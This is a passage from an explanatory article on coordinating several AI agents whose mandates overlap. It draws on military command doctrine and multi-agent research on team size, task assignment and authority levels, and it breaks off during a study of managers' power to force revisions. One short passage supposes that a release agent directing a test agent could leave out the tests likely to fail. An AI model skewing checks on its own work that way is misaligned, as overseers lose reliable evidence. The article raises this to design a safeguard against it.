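# Coordinating Multiple AI Agents with Overlapping Mandates and Priority Rules

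## Background: overlapping mandates and the two traditions that study them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. An agent's mandate is the set of tasks, resources and decisions that someone has made it responsible for. When several agents work on one task, their mandates often overlap, so two or more may change the same thing or decide the same question. Someone then has to settle whose plan comes first, how closely the other agents must follow it, and what happens if it is wrong. Armed forces have long had a version of this problem among human commanders, and computer scientists have worked on it for programs since about 1980.

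### Why organisations run several agents at once

A language model by itself converts one text into another. In a survey of the field, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that turns a language model into an agent. At each turn the model receives the history of its observations, reasoning and actions, writes further reasoning, and then picks an action based on both, such as a search or a command. The result joins the history and the loop runs again. Several such loops can run side by side, with roles such as manager, worker and critic, and communicate through messages or a shared memory.

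Some groups of AI agents are now very large. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that this took 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company said the work cost millions of dollars, and described the dispute over credit that followed. By OpenAI's account, nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours resolving a related question about the Euler equations, after which people at the company gave Navier–Stokes priority and moved agents to it from other problems.

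Nobody knows whether the job needed 10,000 agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said 1,000 might have done nearly as well and attributes most of the result to the underlying model. The article also reports that in Anthropic's measurements of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had longer.

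Extra agents largely save an organisation time, but output grows more slowly than the number of agents. Economists describe this loss with λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter. In the usual form of the model, N workers do as much as N^λ workers who never get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, much like human teams. On that estimate, 100 agents do the work of 10 to 25. Understanding AI also mentions a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley that suggests teams can do more than save time, at least on a few benchmarks. Teams scored higher than single agents that had ample time, and the single agent could not do one of the tasks at all. Whether teams can do more, or only the same things sooner, is an open question.

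Another reason to divide work among agents is that a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, splits large jobs between planner agents that never write code and worker agents that never plan. Lin thinks lone agents drift on long jobs because they have to hold both the goal and the details in context. He suspects that reducing what each agent has to hold matters more than working in parallel, though he is a developer interpreting his own system.

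When many developers share a codebase and each sends an agent to do a job, the agents end up working alongside one another whether or not anyone planned it. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, call this setting multi-agent "by necessity". It appears to be common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from agents, in which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's and 40.2% of the repositories had at least one such overlap. Changes that are open at the same time do not necessarily conflict. The paper's researchers replayed 716 pairs and found that 167 conflicted in the text of the code, but they had deliberately over-represented pairs from different makes of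 agent, so this result does not estimate the overall rate.

### Disjoint mandates, overlapping mandates and competing goals

Agents whose mandates do not overlap need very little coordination. If one agent updates a version number while another sets a cache limit in a separate module, ordinary merging software can combine their work. Because these changes do not clash, the agents do not need a priority rule, meaning a rule fixed in advance about whose plan or request prevails in a given kind of clash.

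Agents with competing goals are at the other extreme. An agent that buys for one firm and an agent that sells for another share no purpose that a priority ranking could serve, and usually no superior who could impose one. They settle conflicts through bargaining, contracts and markets instead.

Priority rules are for agents whose mandates overlap but who share a goal, or at least answer to someone who wants both jobs done. Mediratta and colleagues divide such overlaps into two kinds. In a complementary pair, each agent builds one side of an interface, and the two sides have to match. For example, a lookup function that returns a list won't work with calling code that needs a dictionary. In a contradictory pair, both agents must change the same code, and their natural solutions are incompatible. For example, one developer wants a function's second argument to select fields, while another wants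 it to be a compact-output option. The term "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because the agents' plans conflict but their aims are compatible. The researchers kept only pairs for which they had a single solution that satisfied both requests (in this example, two separate parameters).

They then measured how such overlaps affect performance, using a benchmark of 155 pairs of requests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 85 of the pairs under a range of arrangements. A single agent given both requests solved 62% of the contradictory pairs, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, solved 16%. For complementary pairs, the figures were 86% and 57%. Six other combinations of software and model showed a similar drop on contradictory pairs, from 60% to 19% on average. Poor work by individual agents explains only part of the failures. Across the parallel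 arrangements with Opus 4.8, in 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests.

Letting the agents exchange messages helped less than one would expect, and the best messaging arrangement reached only 32% on contradictory pairs. Letting one agent finish before the other began, which is about the simplest priority rule possible, reached 54% at about the same cost as the uncoordinated parallel run. Mediratta and colleagues point out that this approach is limited, since in a queue of 100 agents each would have to wait for 99 others. The experiment also used only pairs, so it doesn't measure how the losses grow with the size of the team.

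Sharing information solves some coordination problems. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Before the Pull Request* that a shared log of who had claimed what cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero, though the log is his own tool. Lin describes a similar problem at Cursor, called "split-brain design," in which two planners unaware of each other built the same concept in different ways. But planners that knew about each other caused even more trouble, because they blocked one another with competing edits, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. An agent can know that another agent needs the same file and still not know which of them should give way.

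### Military doctrine: using forces one does not own

Armed forces meet the same difficulty whenever an operation needs units from several services. For instance, an American joint task force on the ground may depend on aircraft that a regional air commander keeps under his own control so that he can shift them quickly between missions. *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper by the Joint Staff's training division (J7) on doctrine and practices it has seen work, describes this as depending on "access (versus ownership)" to other people's capabilities.

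Military doctrine distinguishes unity of command from unity of effort. Unity of command means that a single commander has the authority to direct all forces in pursuit of a common purpose. Unity of effort means that parties coordinate and cooperate towards an objective they all recognise, even if they belong to different command structures. In a coalition, for example, each nation keeps its own chain of command, so unity of command may be impossible and the partners have to settle for unity of effort.

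The doctrine places the support relationship, in which one commander must aid another without coming under his full command, between full command and mere cooperation. The "supported commander" corresponds to the prioritised agent, whose plan the others must fit around for a stated task. The "supporting commander" corresponds to a supporting agent, which must help with that task while keeping its own mandate. The establishing authority above them is the person or agent that assigns priority, sets its limits and settles disputes.

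Priority here belongs to a task. Joint Staff J7 give the example of a ground commander who is the supported commander for offensive operations in his area and also a supporting commander for special forces' raids there at the same time. The establishing authority must separately decide how much the supported commander may order. Support is a command relationship rather than a favour between equals, because a common superior imposes it and can enforce it. Agents deployed by one company have such a superior, but agents from different companies generally do not, so unity of effort may be the most they can achieve.

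Only some of this carries over to software. The paper relies heavily on trust and personal relationships between commanders, and a designer of agents cannot count on either. But the paper also says the arrangement must not depend on them alone, because headquarters rotate every 6, 9 or 12 months and newcomers need relationships they can "fall in on". Agents rotate far faster, and a new one starts with only its model's training and whatever text it is given. This is why Cursor's agents maintained a "field guide" that every new agent received at startup, as The Decoder describes. The case for writing the rules down is therefore stronger for agents than for officers. Accountability carries over less well. A commander who delegates authority remains answerable for the result, but a program cannot be answerable in that sense, so responsibility has to rest with the people who deployed it.

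### Multi-agent systems research: programs with partial information

The other tradition began around 1980 under the name distributed artificial intelligence. A typical early problem was a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. Each station detects vehicles only in its own area, and sending all the data to a centre requires too much communication. Researchers asked how such programs could divide the work and exchange partial plans, and when a program could abandon a commitment that other programs' plans relied on.

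Researchers in this tradition are wary of central coordination. Mediratta and colleagues restate the old objections that a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck, slows everything down, and halts the whole system if it fails. They cite work from 2000 by Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso (Stone co-wrote both works). Doctrine is about how much an existing authority should delegate, whereas multi-agent researchers more often start with separate programs and work out how much these can manage among themselves. A team of language-model agents usually needs something of both approaches, because it has a superior that cannot attend to every edit.

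The older results need one correction before anyone applies them to language-model agents. A hand-written program stores a commitment as data and keeps it because its code makes it do so. Language-model agents make commitments in ordinary prose, and in the benchmark runs some pairs agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. These agents may need enforcement to follow rules that the older programs would have followed automatically.

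### A running example

In an invented example, a company has four agents, one code repository and ten test machines. The security agent must patch a flaw, the release agent must ship the next version, and the database agent must migrate the company's data to a new layout. The test agent has no deadline; its standing job is to keep the test suite sound. An engineering lead set all four to work and is their establishing authority.

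All four agents are allowed to edit the schema file, which lists the tables and columns of the database. The patch adds a column to the users table, while the migration splits that table in two. Each of these edits makes sense on its own. The release agent needs the file to stay unchanged until the version ships, and the test agent keeps sample data that has to match the file. The mandates also overlap on whether the version is fit to ship, since the release, security and test agents could each claim the final decision. The ten machines will not be enough if all the agents want to test on the same afternoon.

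Suppose the lead decides that the flaw is urgent and makes the security agent the prioritised agent for the patch. The other three become supporting agents for that task but still have their own work to do. Her decision leaves most questions open, including whether the security agent may order the database agent to stop a migration halfway or only ask it to, and whether the security agent's priority extends to the machines.

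The lead has to divide the task among the agents, choose how much authority the prioritised agent has, and write down who has priority for which task. The other agents need a way to plan around the prioritised agent's plan and a statement of the support they must give it. The lead also needs a rule for conflicts over instructions and shared resources, another for errors by the prioritised agent, and a procedure for transferring priority from one agent to another. Finally, she has to decide how to enforce and test the arrangement.

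## Dividing the task among agents

Before dividing a task, a lead should check that the time saved is worth the effort of agreeing on interfaces, reporting progress and combining the results.

### How coordination costs limit the size of a team

Suppose a job contains 12 hours of work that any number of agents can share equally, and that each pair of agents needs 0.25 hours to coordinate. A team of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the job takes

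T(n) = 12/n + 0.25 · n(n−1)/2 hours.

One agent takes 12 hours, two take 6.25, three take 4.75, four take 4.5 and five take about 4.9. The best number is therefore four. Ten agents would need 12.45 hours, which is longer than one agent takes alone.

If the agents coordinate only through one lead agent that also does a share of the work, there are n−1 links instead of n(n−1)/2, and coordination time falls to 0.25 · (n−1) hours. The best number of agents rises to seven, and the job takes about 3.2 hours.

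The fastest team isn't necessarily the best value. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests comparing designs that differ by one agent and weighing only what that agent adds against the resources it uses. In the pairwise version of the example, the second agent saves almost six hours and raises the total from 12 to 12.5 agent-hours. The fourth saves only 15 minutes and raises the total from 14.25 to 18. A lead who pays for agents' time might well stop at two or three agents.

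The formula doesn't account for work that has to happen in order. If three of the 12 hours go to a design that everyone else must wait for, no team can finish in under three hours. The formula can also overstate the time spent on conversation, because it adds up the pairs' conversations even though separate pairs can talk at the same time. Finally, it assumes that the lead never becomes a bottleneck and that a team's result is as good as a single agent's.

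Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, ran teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web development tasks and counted tokens, the fragments of text that providers usually charge for. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew, so eight was not the cheapest team size. The token counts don't measure speed or quality. Wu and colleagues also built a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, which leaves fewer links between agents. It used about as many tokens as rival systems but took longer.

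### Which tasks gain from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and the other agents communicate only with it. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

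The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Every combination had the same tools and task prompts. Each team also had the same total computing budget as a single agent, and its members had to share it.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate, and the relative change in that rate when a team did the work instead.

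| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
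| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9%) and Workbench (+6%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than whether a team was used.

The agents' records show why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and another the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, but a centralised team still had one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the agent that did the crafting contributed anything.

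Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the term in their statistical model for extra agents helping less on easier tasks does not pass their strictest check, which accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The term that does pass is the single agent's success rate, whose positive effect shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The 45% figure is a good reason to try a single agent first, but a lead shouldn't treat it as a cut-off.

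The structure of a team also affects how errors spread. In an independent team, agents don't check each other's work, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer. An orchestrator can catch the mistake first. Kim and colleagues estimate "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, where a single agent counts as 1. These estimates reflect how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text of the agents' records. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

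Orchestrators helped most with omissions, where an agent loses track of something established earlier. The omission rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, were most common in hybrid teams (12.4%, against 1.8% in centralised teams). Other experiments vary only the orchestrator's authority, but these results don't isolate its effect because the orchestrator also checked the work and controlled the flow of messages.

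Coordination grew almost as fast as the pairwise formula predicts, with turns per team rising roughly as the 1.7th power of team size. Kim and colleagues infer that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. But when they varied team size for two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. They did not tune the prompts for each structure, and they used only 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so the best team sizes may have changed since.

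### Separating teamwork from extra computing

Equal budgets remove one of the main reasons for using a team, which is to spend more computing on a problem than one agent can use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system designed to spend more. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window so that it isn't lost if the text gets too long. The lead then creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window, and report what they find. It combines their reports and decides whether to create more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches claims to sources.

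On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The team did especially well on questions that could be split into many separate searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Running searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the teams' benefit may have come from using more tokens.

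Early versions of the system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead's instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompts also set the team size at one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts that agents can work on independently.

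To measure the effect of teamwork itself, researchers have to give a single agent a comparable amount of computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could make repeated attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote over five separate attempts reached 74.7%. Similarly, in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team given two to three times as much computing as a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9%.

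Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that if all the agents receive the same relevant information, discussion cannot add to it. Discussion may still help by making the models reason more, but so would giving one model more time. Pooling information can help only if agents have different evidence, pass it on and interpret it correctly. Anthropic's subagents had different evidence because they searched in different places.

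These comparisons don't rule out teams for large practical jobs. A majority vote works when answers are short enough to match, but it can't choose among five different designs for a database migration. A lead may also want a team because she needs the work sooner. She can still use the comparisons to test any proposed team by asking whether its members would see or do different things, or would all work through the same material.

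### Cutting by area, function or stage

A lead can cut a task by area, by function or by stage. Whichever she picks, some overlaps remain.

Dividing the task by area gives each agent its own files, folders or part of the system. The military equivalent is an area of operations, which a joint commander assigns to a land or naval commander. According to Joint Staff J7, it should be large enough for that commander to accomplish his mission and protect his forces. Inside it, he is normally the supported commander and decides which targets come first and when forces strike them. Assigning areas therefore settles many questions of priority in advance, since whoever holds an area has the first claim there.

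Joint Staff J7 warn, however, that boundaries are "potential seams". If an enemy moves back and forth across a line, for example, the commander on each side may see only half of what he is doing. Joint Staff J7 advise planners to consider political, social and physical divisions, as well as the enemy, before drawing a boundary. The commander of the coalition against Islamic State and his subordinates spent significant time on a single boundary for one important operation.

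In software, the seams are the interfaces between agents' areas. The agents no longer edit the same files, but the two sides of each interface still have to match. The lead should put boundaries where few calls cross them, even if they don't follow the folder structure. She also has to remember that some people won't observe her boundaries. Joint Staff J7 make this point about host governments and aid organisations, and in a shared repository it applies to human developers and other teams' agents.

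When a lead divides the task by function, each agent does one kind of work wherever it arises. Special forces, engineers and aircraft operate this way across several commanders' areas. Mandates then overlap wherever two functions need the same thing. The company in the running example has divided its work by function, so its security, release, database and test agents all have an interest in one schema file.

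Functional units and area commanders also depend on each other. Joint Staff J7 describes area commanders who need intelligence from the functional task forces, which need the commanders' help with medical evacuation and rapid reaction forces. Area commanders often feel that they have too little authority over the other forces in their areas, although they tend to become more comfortable with those forces over time. A lead who assigns some agents by area and others by function should expect the same friction and say which agent supports which for each task.

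Functional overlaps do much less harm when agents only read. Two of Anthropic's subagents wasted money by searching for the same supply chains, but didn't damage each other's work. If two agents both rewrite the users table, they can leave it unusable. This may partly explain why research and financial analysis have suited teams of agents better than coding has.

When a lead divides a task by stage, each agent finishes its part and hands the result to the next. For example, one agent writes a specification, another writes the code and a third tests it. Only one agent works on a given item at a time, so most of the overlap is at the handover. If there are several items, agents can still work in parallel, with one testing an item while another codes the next. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) provides some support for this approach. Its agents did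 better on handovers than on tasks that required them to act at the same moment, although language models overall earned only about 6% of the available reward.

Stages have their own drawbacks. A mistake in the specification carries into every later stage, and the agents need a rule about whether the tester can send work back or has to fix it. Stages also save no time on a single item. If three agents in a chain each need four hours, the item takes 12 hours, plus handovers.

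A lead can combine these approaches. In the running example, she could keep the four functions but make the schema file the database agent's area, so that the security agent has to request its new column instead of adding it. A lock on the file would stop the two agents from editing it at the same time, but someone would still have to decide what the users table should look like.

### Assigning the pieces to agents

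In central assignment, a lead decides which agent gets which piece. Kawabe and Takano (2026), in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, built a layered system that does this for teams of household robots. A global planner splits up the user's instruction. The next layer assigns the parts to types of robot, since robots of the same type have the same skills. Agents in the bottom layer turn each robot's part into a formal planning problem, which a conventional planning program solves. If the program fails, the agent either revises its piece or passes the problem up to the agent that assigned it.

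The system succeeded on 95% of compound tasks and 84% of complex ones, but only 60% of tasks with vague instructions. Kawabe and Takano attribute about 59 percentage points of the overall success rate to the layered structure. Their result supports central assignment when the planner has information about what each robot can do and a program can check the plans. An agent leading other software agents often has less information about which of them would do a job well or have time for it.

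The Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, assigns tasks by having agents bid on them. An agent that has a task to hand out acts as its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and states which agents are eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Agents that receive it compare it with any other announcements and bid on the tasks that suit them. The manager awards the contract to the agent with the best bid. That agent, called the contractor, does the work and reports its progress and final result to the manager.

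A contractor can become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the parts, so neither role is permanent. Smith's example was a sensor network, where a manager may not know which stations are well placed to observe a given area. The protocol works less well if bids are unreliable. A language model's bid can describe it as good at a task without any record to support that, so it would be wise to compare bids with past results.

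Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, dispense with bids and route work by expertise and load. Each agent keeps a count of its unfinished tasks of each type and an estimate of its success rate on that type. When agent i receives a task, it calculates a score for each neighbouring agent j:

score = (B_i − B_j) + V · (q_j − q_i).

B is the number of unfinished tasks, q is the success rate, and V is a weight that the designer sets. Agent i passes the task to the highest-scoring neighbour if its score exceeds a small margin (1 in the experiments), and otherwise keeps it. Suppose agent i has six unfinished maths tasks and a success rate of 50%, while its neighbour has ten and a rate of 80%. With V at 20, the score is −4 + 6 = 2, so the task moves to the busier but better agent. If the neighbour had 12 unfinished tasks, the score would be 0 and the task would stay. A limit of three transfers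 prevents agents from passing a task around forever.

In a group of three different models, raising V from 0 to 80 increased accuracy on a set of maths problems from 44% to 74%. With V at 80, however, the strongest model produced about 99% of the final answers, so the group did best when it hardly divided the work. Huang and colleagues also report 4.7 to 22.7 times the throughput of a rival system, but that system handled only one task at a time. They used small models and benchmark questions whose answers a program could check, and they fixed the success rates before the final test. Agents' success rates would be much harder to measure in open-ended work.

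In 2004, Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić published a classification of robot task-assignment problems that shows when the best assignment is easy to find. It sorts problems by whether each robot can do one task at a time or several, whether each task needs one robot or several, and whether the planner assigns only current tasks or also schedules later ones. These distinctions apply to software agents too.

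Dividing tasks is easy when each agent does one task, each task needs one agent, and nothing has to be scheduled. Standard algorithms quickly find the best assignment, even for large teams, but handing out tasks one by one may miss it. Suppose agent A needs one hour for a review and two for a script, while agent B needs two hours for the review and six for the script. A manager who assigns the review first will give it to A, leaving B to spend six hours on the script, for a total of seven. Giving the script to A and the review to B takes a total of four hours.

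Most other cases are NP-hard, which means that every known method guaranteed to find the best answer can take time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. These cases include scheduling a series of tasks for each robot and choosing groups of robots for tasks that need several at once. Ten jobs can be assigned to four agents in 4^10, or about a million, ways, even ignoring the order of the jobs. A computer can check that many, but each further job quadruples the number. Designers of larger systems therefore usually settle for a good assignment instead of the best one.

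Software makes part of this easier, because a company can often start another copy of an agent instead of waiting for a busy one. But in their basic categories, Gerkey and Matarić assume that the value of giving a task to one robot doesn't depend on who gets the others, and they treat linked tasks as a separate difficulty. Overlapping mandates are linked in this way. In the running example, no matter which agent the lead gives the migration to, it will still split the table to which the security patch adds a column.

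## Choosing how much authority the prioritised agent has

Once a lead has named a prioritised agent for a task, she has to decide what it may tell the other agents to do. In the running example, suppose the security patch is finished and the lead gives the release agent priority for shipping the next version. The release agent needs help from the test agent, which also has to maintain a test suite and serve two other agents. The lead could give the release agent anything from a right to be consulted to almost complete control over the test agent.

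### Four levels of authority

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2013) sets out four levels of authority that are useful here: coordinating authority, support, tactical control and operational control.

The holder of coordinating authority can require others to consult about a specified task, but can't compel them to agree. The Joint Chiefs regard this authority as a form of consultation rather than command, and think it suits planning better than operations.

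In a support relationship, the supported commander can give the supporting commander "general direction" unless their common superior limits this authority. General direction includes choosing the objectives and their order, setting the timing and duration of the help, and giving any other instructions needed for coordination. The supporting commander chooses the forces, tactics and methods. The Joint Chiefs describe support as "a somewhat vague but very flexible arrangement", so the superior must make sure both commanders know how far the supported commander's authority extends.

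Tactical control lets a commander direct in detail the movements that an assigned task requires. A commander with tactical control of aircraft, for example, can direct their sorties but can't change the function of their unit's commander, reorganise the unit or manage its supplies.

Operational control adds the power to assign new tasks, reorganise forces, decide who reports to whom and suspend officers. It still excludes logistics, administration, discipline and unit training unless a superior adds them.

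For the release agent and the test agent, the four levels might translate as follows.

| Authority | What the release agent may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating authority | Require the test agent to comment on the release plan before either of them acts on it | Make the test agent accept the plan |
| Support | Decide which features the test agent checks first and when it reports | Choose the tests or the way the test agent runs them |
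| Tactical control | Order particular runs, such as the payment tests at 2 p.m. and the login tests straight after | Turn the test agent into a bug fixer |
| Operational control | Give the test agent other work, split its job among several copies, or pause it | Change its budget, access rights or underlying model |

Each step up also gives the release agent more influence over the evidence about its own work. Its job is to ship, which gives it a reason to leave out the tests most likely to fail, and with tactical control it could do so without exceeding its authority. The lead can reduce this risk at any level by having the test agent report its results directly to her.

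She doesn't have to adopt any level exactly as the Joint Chiefs define it in the publication, which they have since reissued in two volumes. Their *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes doctrine as official advice that leaves the final judgment to the commander. Joint Staff J7 reports that one task force invented "TACON (+)", which added to tactical control the power to assign tasks and position units, but not to reorganise them.

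That task force was trying to prevent a common misunderstanding, in which a commander who receives tactical control of a unit often thinks he owns it for the task, while the commander who provided it thinks he still controls its missions and priorities. Joint Staff J7 recommends a table showing who holds which power. Two agents could likewise interpret the name of an authority level differently, so the lead should also give them a list of permitted orders.

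### Owning a force or having access to it

Joint Staff J7 offers two questions for deciding whether a commander should get operational control. The first is whether he needs to own the force, through operational or tactical control, or only needs access to its capabilities, through support. The second is whether his headquarters has the capacity and expertise to take on the responsibilities of ownership.

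If the release agent needs a full set of test results by Thursday, access is enough. It might need ownership in the last hour before a release, when the result of each run determines which run should come next. But an agent that directs every test has to keep the test details in its context window along with the release plan, and it may choose tests less well than the agent that maintains them.

Giving one command ownership of a force can also deprive others of it. *The challenging world of command and support relationships* (Redfern and Cornett, 2018), by two US Army officers, describes exercises involving sustainment brigades, which supply other units. In one exercise, a corps placed a brigade under a division's operational control. Movements in the division's rear area were better coordinated and more secure than in earlier exercises. But the brigade's parent command could no longer reorganise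 it and had trouble seeing what assets the brigade had available. Many of those assets went underused while other brigades were short of them.

In another exercise, a brigade was assigned only to support a division. Staff from both spent hours planning to reorganise the brigade for a river crossing. They realised that the division had no authority to do this only when the plan reached the brigade's deputy commander. The parent command opposed the plan because the brigade still had other units to supply.

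A third division ordered its supporting brigade to move two battalions and to prioritise ammunition and major equipment. The parent command, which had kept authority over both decisions, refused the move because it would have hurt supply elsewhere, but approved the new priorities. Redfern and Cornett draw these cases from training exercises and don't compare results systematically, but the cases do show why a superior might refuse a request that makes sense to everyone directly involved.

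The test agent is in a similar position to these brigades, since the security and database agents also rely on it. If the release agent owned it, those two agents would have to ask the release agent for tests. Unlike a general, the lead could start a second copy of the test agent and let the release agent own that one. But the copies would still compete for the ten test machines, and the lead would have to stop them from making conflicting changes to the test suite.

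### Whether support is a form of command

Military writers disagree about how much authority support involves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it "a command authority", but Prescott (2022), in *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships*, an article from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, argues that it is not a command relationship and that supported and supporting commanders have no authority over each other. The disagreement also exists within the US military, since Prescott is a US Army officer, and Redfern and Cornett also state that the Army's support relationships carry no command authority.

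In practice, the two accounts give the supported commander much the same job. In Prescott's version, the supported commander still states his intent, sets priorities and gives general direction about when and where to act, while the supporting commander decides how to act and with what. The accounts differ on what happens when the two commanders disagree. For the Joint Chiefs, the supported commander's direction carries authority within the limits the superior has set. Joint Staff J7 add that he can send back a supporting commander's plan if it poses an unacceptable risk to the mission. Prescott expects the two headquarters to work out the details in advance, and the establishing authority to settle whatever they can't agree on.

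Prescott wrote that NATO had no approved definition of the relationship. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) has since updated the guidance on it, so his article may not fully match current doctrine.

A lead has to choose between these versions because her agents will sometimes disagree. Suppose the release agent tells the test agent to run the payment tests first, but the test agent would start with login because the security patch changed it. Under the American version, the test agent runs the payment tests first and can raise its objection with the lead. Under Prescott's version, it can refuse to proceed until she decides. She can then stop a bad order before anyone acts on it, but if she reads her messages twice a day, both agents may spend hours waiting. The American version is therefore more practical for routine decisions that are easy to reverse, and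 she can make the harder ones herself.

Prescott also warns against confusing support with a "main effort", the activity that a commander considers crucial to the success of his mission. If the lead announces that the release is this week's main effort, all four agents learn which work matters most, but not whether the release agent may direct the test agent. Those two agents might then make opposite assumptions about it.

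Prescott advises against using support relationships when a single commander already has enough authority and forces for a mission. That commander should give orders in the usual way and name a main effort to show where to concentrate. Prescott also argues that the supported commander should be the headquarters best able to plan and coordinate the task, which is not always the one that holds the area. By that reasoning, even if the lead assigns the schema file to the database agent, another agent might be better placed to direct a particular change to it.

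### An experiment on the power to force revision

This doctrine comes from experience with human commanders, but authority may affect language-model agents differently. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) studied one kind of authority, a manager's power to reject work and make the worker revise it.

The teams wrote business reports about gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. In each team, a researcher agent gathered the material, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report and a critic checked it. A manager agent passed the work from one to the next. In hierarchical teams, the manager could return work at most twice per report, with instructions that the worker had to follow. In flat teams, the manager could only comment, and its prompt specified that it had no authority to reject work.

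One team of each kind reported on each of 43 laptops, for 86 runs in total. The researchers assigned five recent models to the roles at random but gave both teams the same assignment for each laptop. The workers' prompts, tools and data were also the same.

The five models then scored every report from 1 to 5. Flat teams scored higher on utility, which covers the quality of the analysis and recommendations (4.72 against 4.62, d = 0.42), and on clarity of writing (d = 0.34). The d value is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both differences were only about 0.09 points. On the overall score, which also included the accuracy of the specifications, the flat team's report scored higher for 28 laptops and the hierarchical team's for 14, with one tie. Hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

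The two kinds of report were about equally long, but the hierarchical ones contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Judges also marked them down for padding and for less strategic depth. Agachan and colleagues compared successive drafts to find where the hedging came from. The hierarchical writer's first draft closely resembled the flat team's report in hedging, vocabulary and length. In the 31 runs with a second draft, that draft contained about two more hedges per thousand words than the first. A typical revision kept the analysis and 88% of the previous text, but softened some claims and added qualifications.

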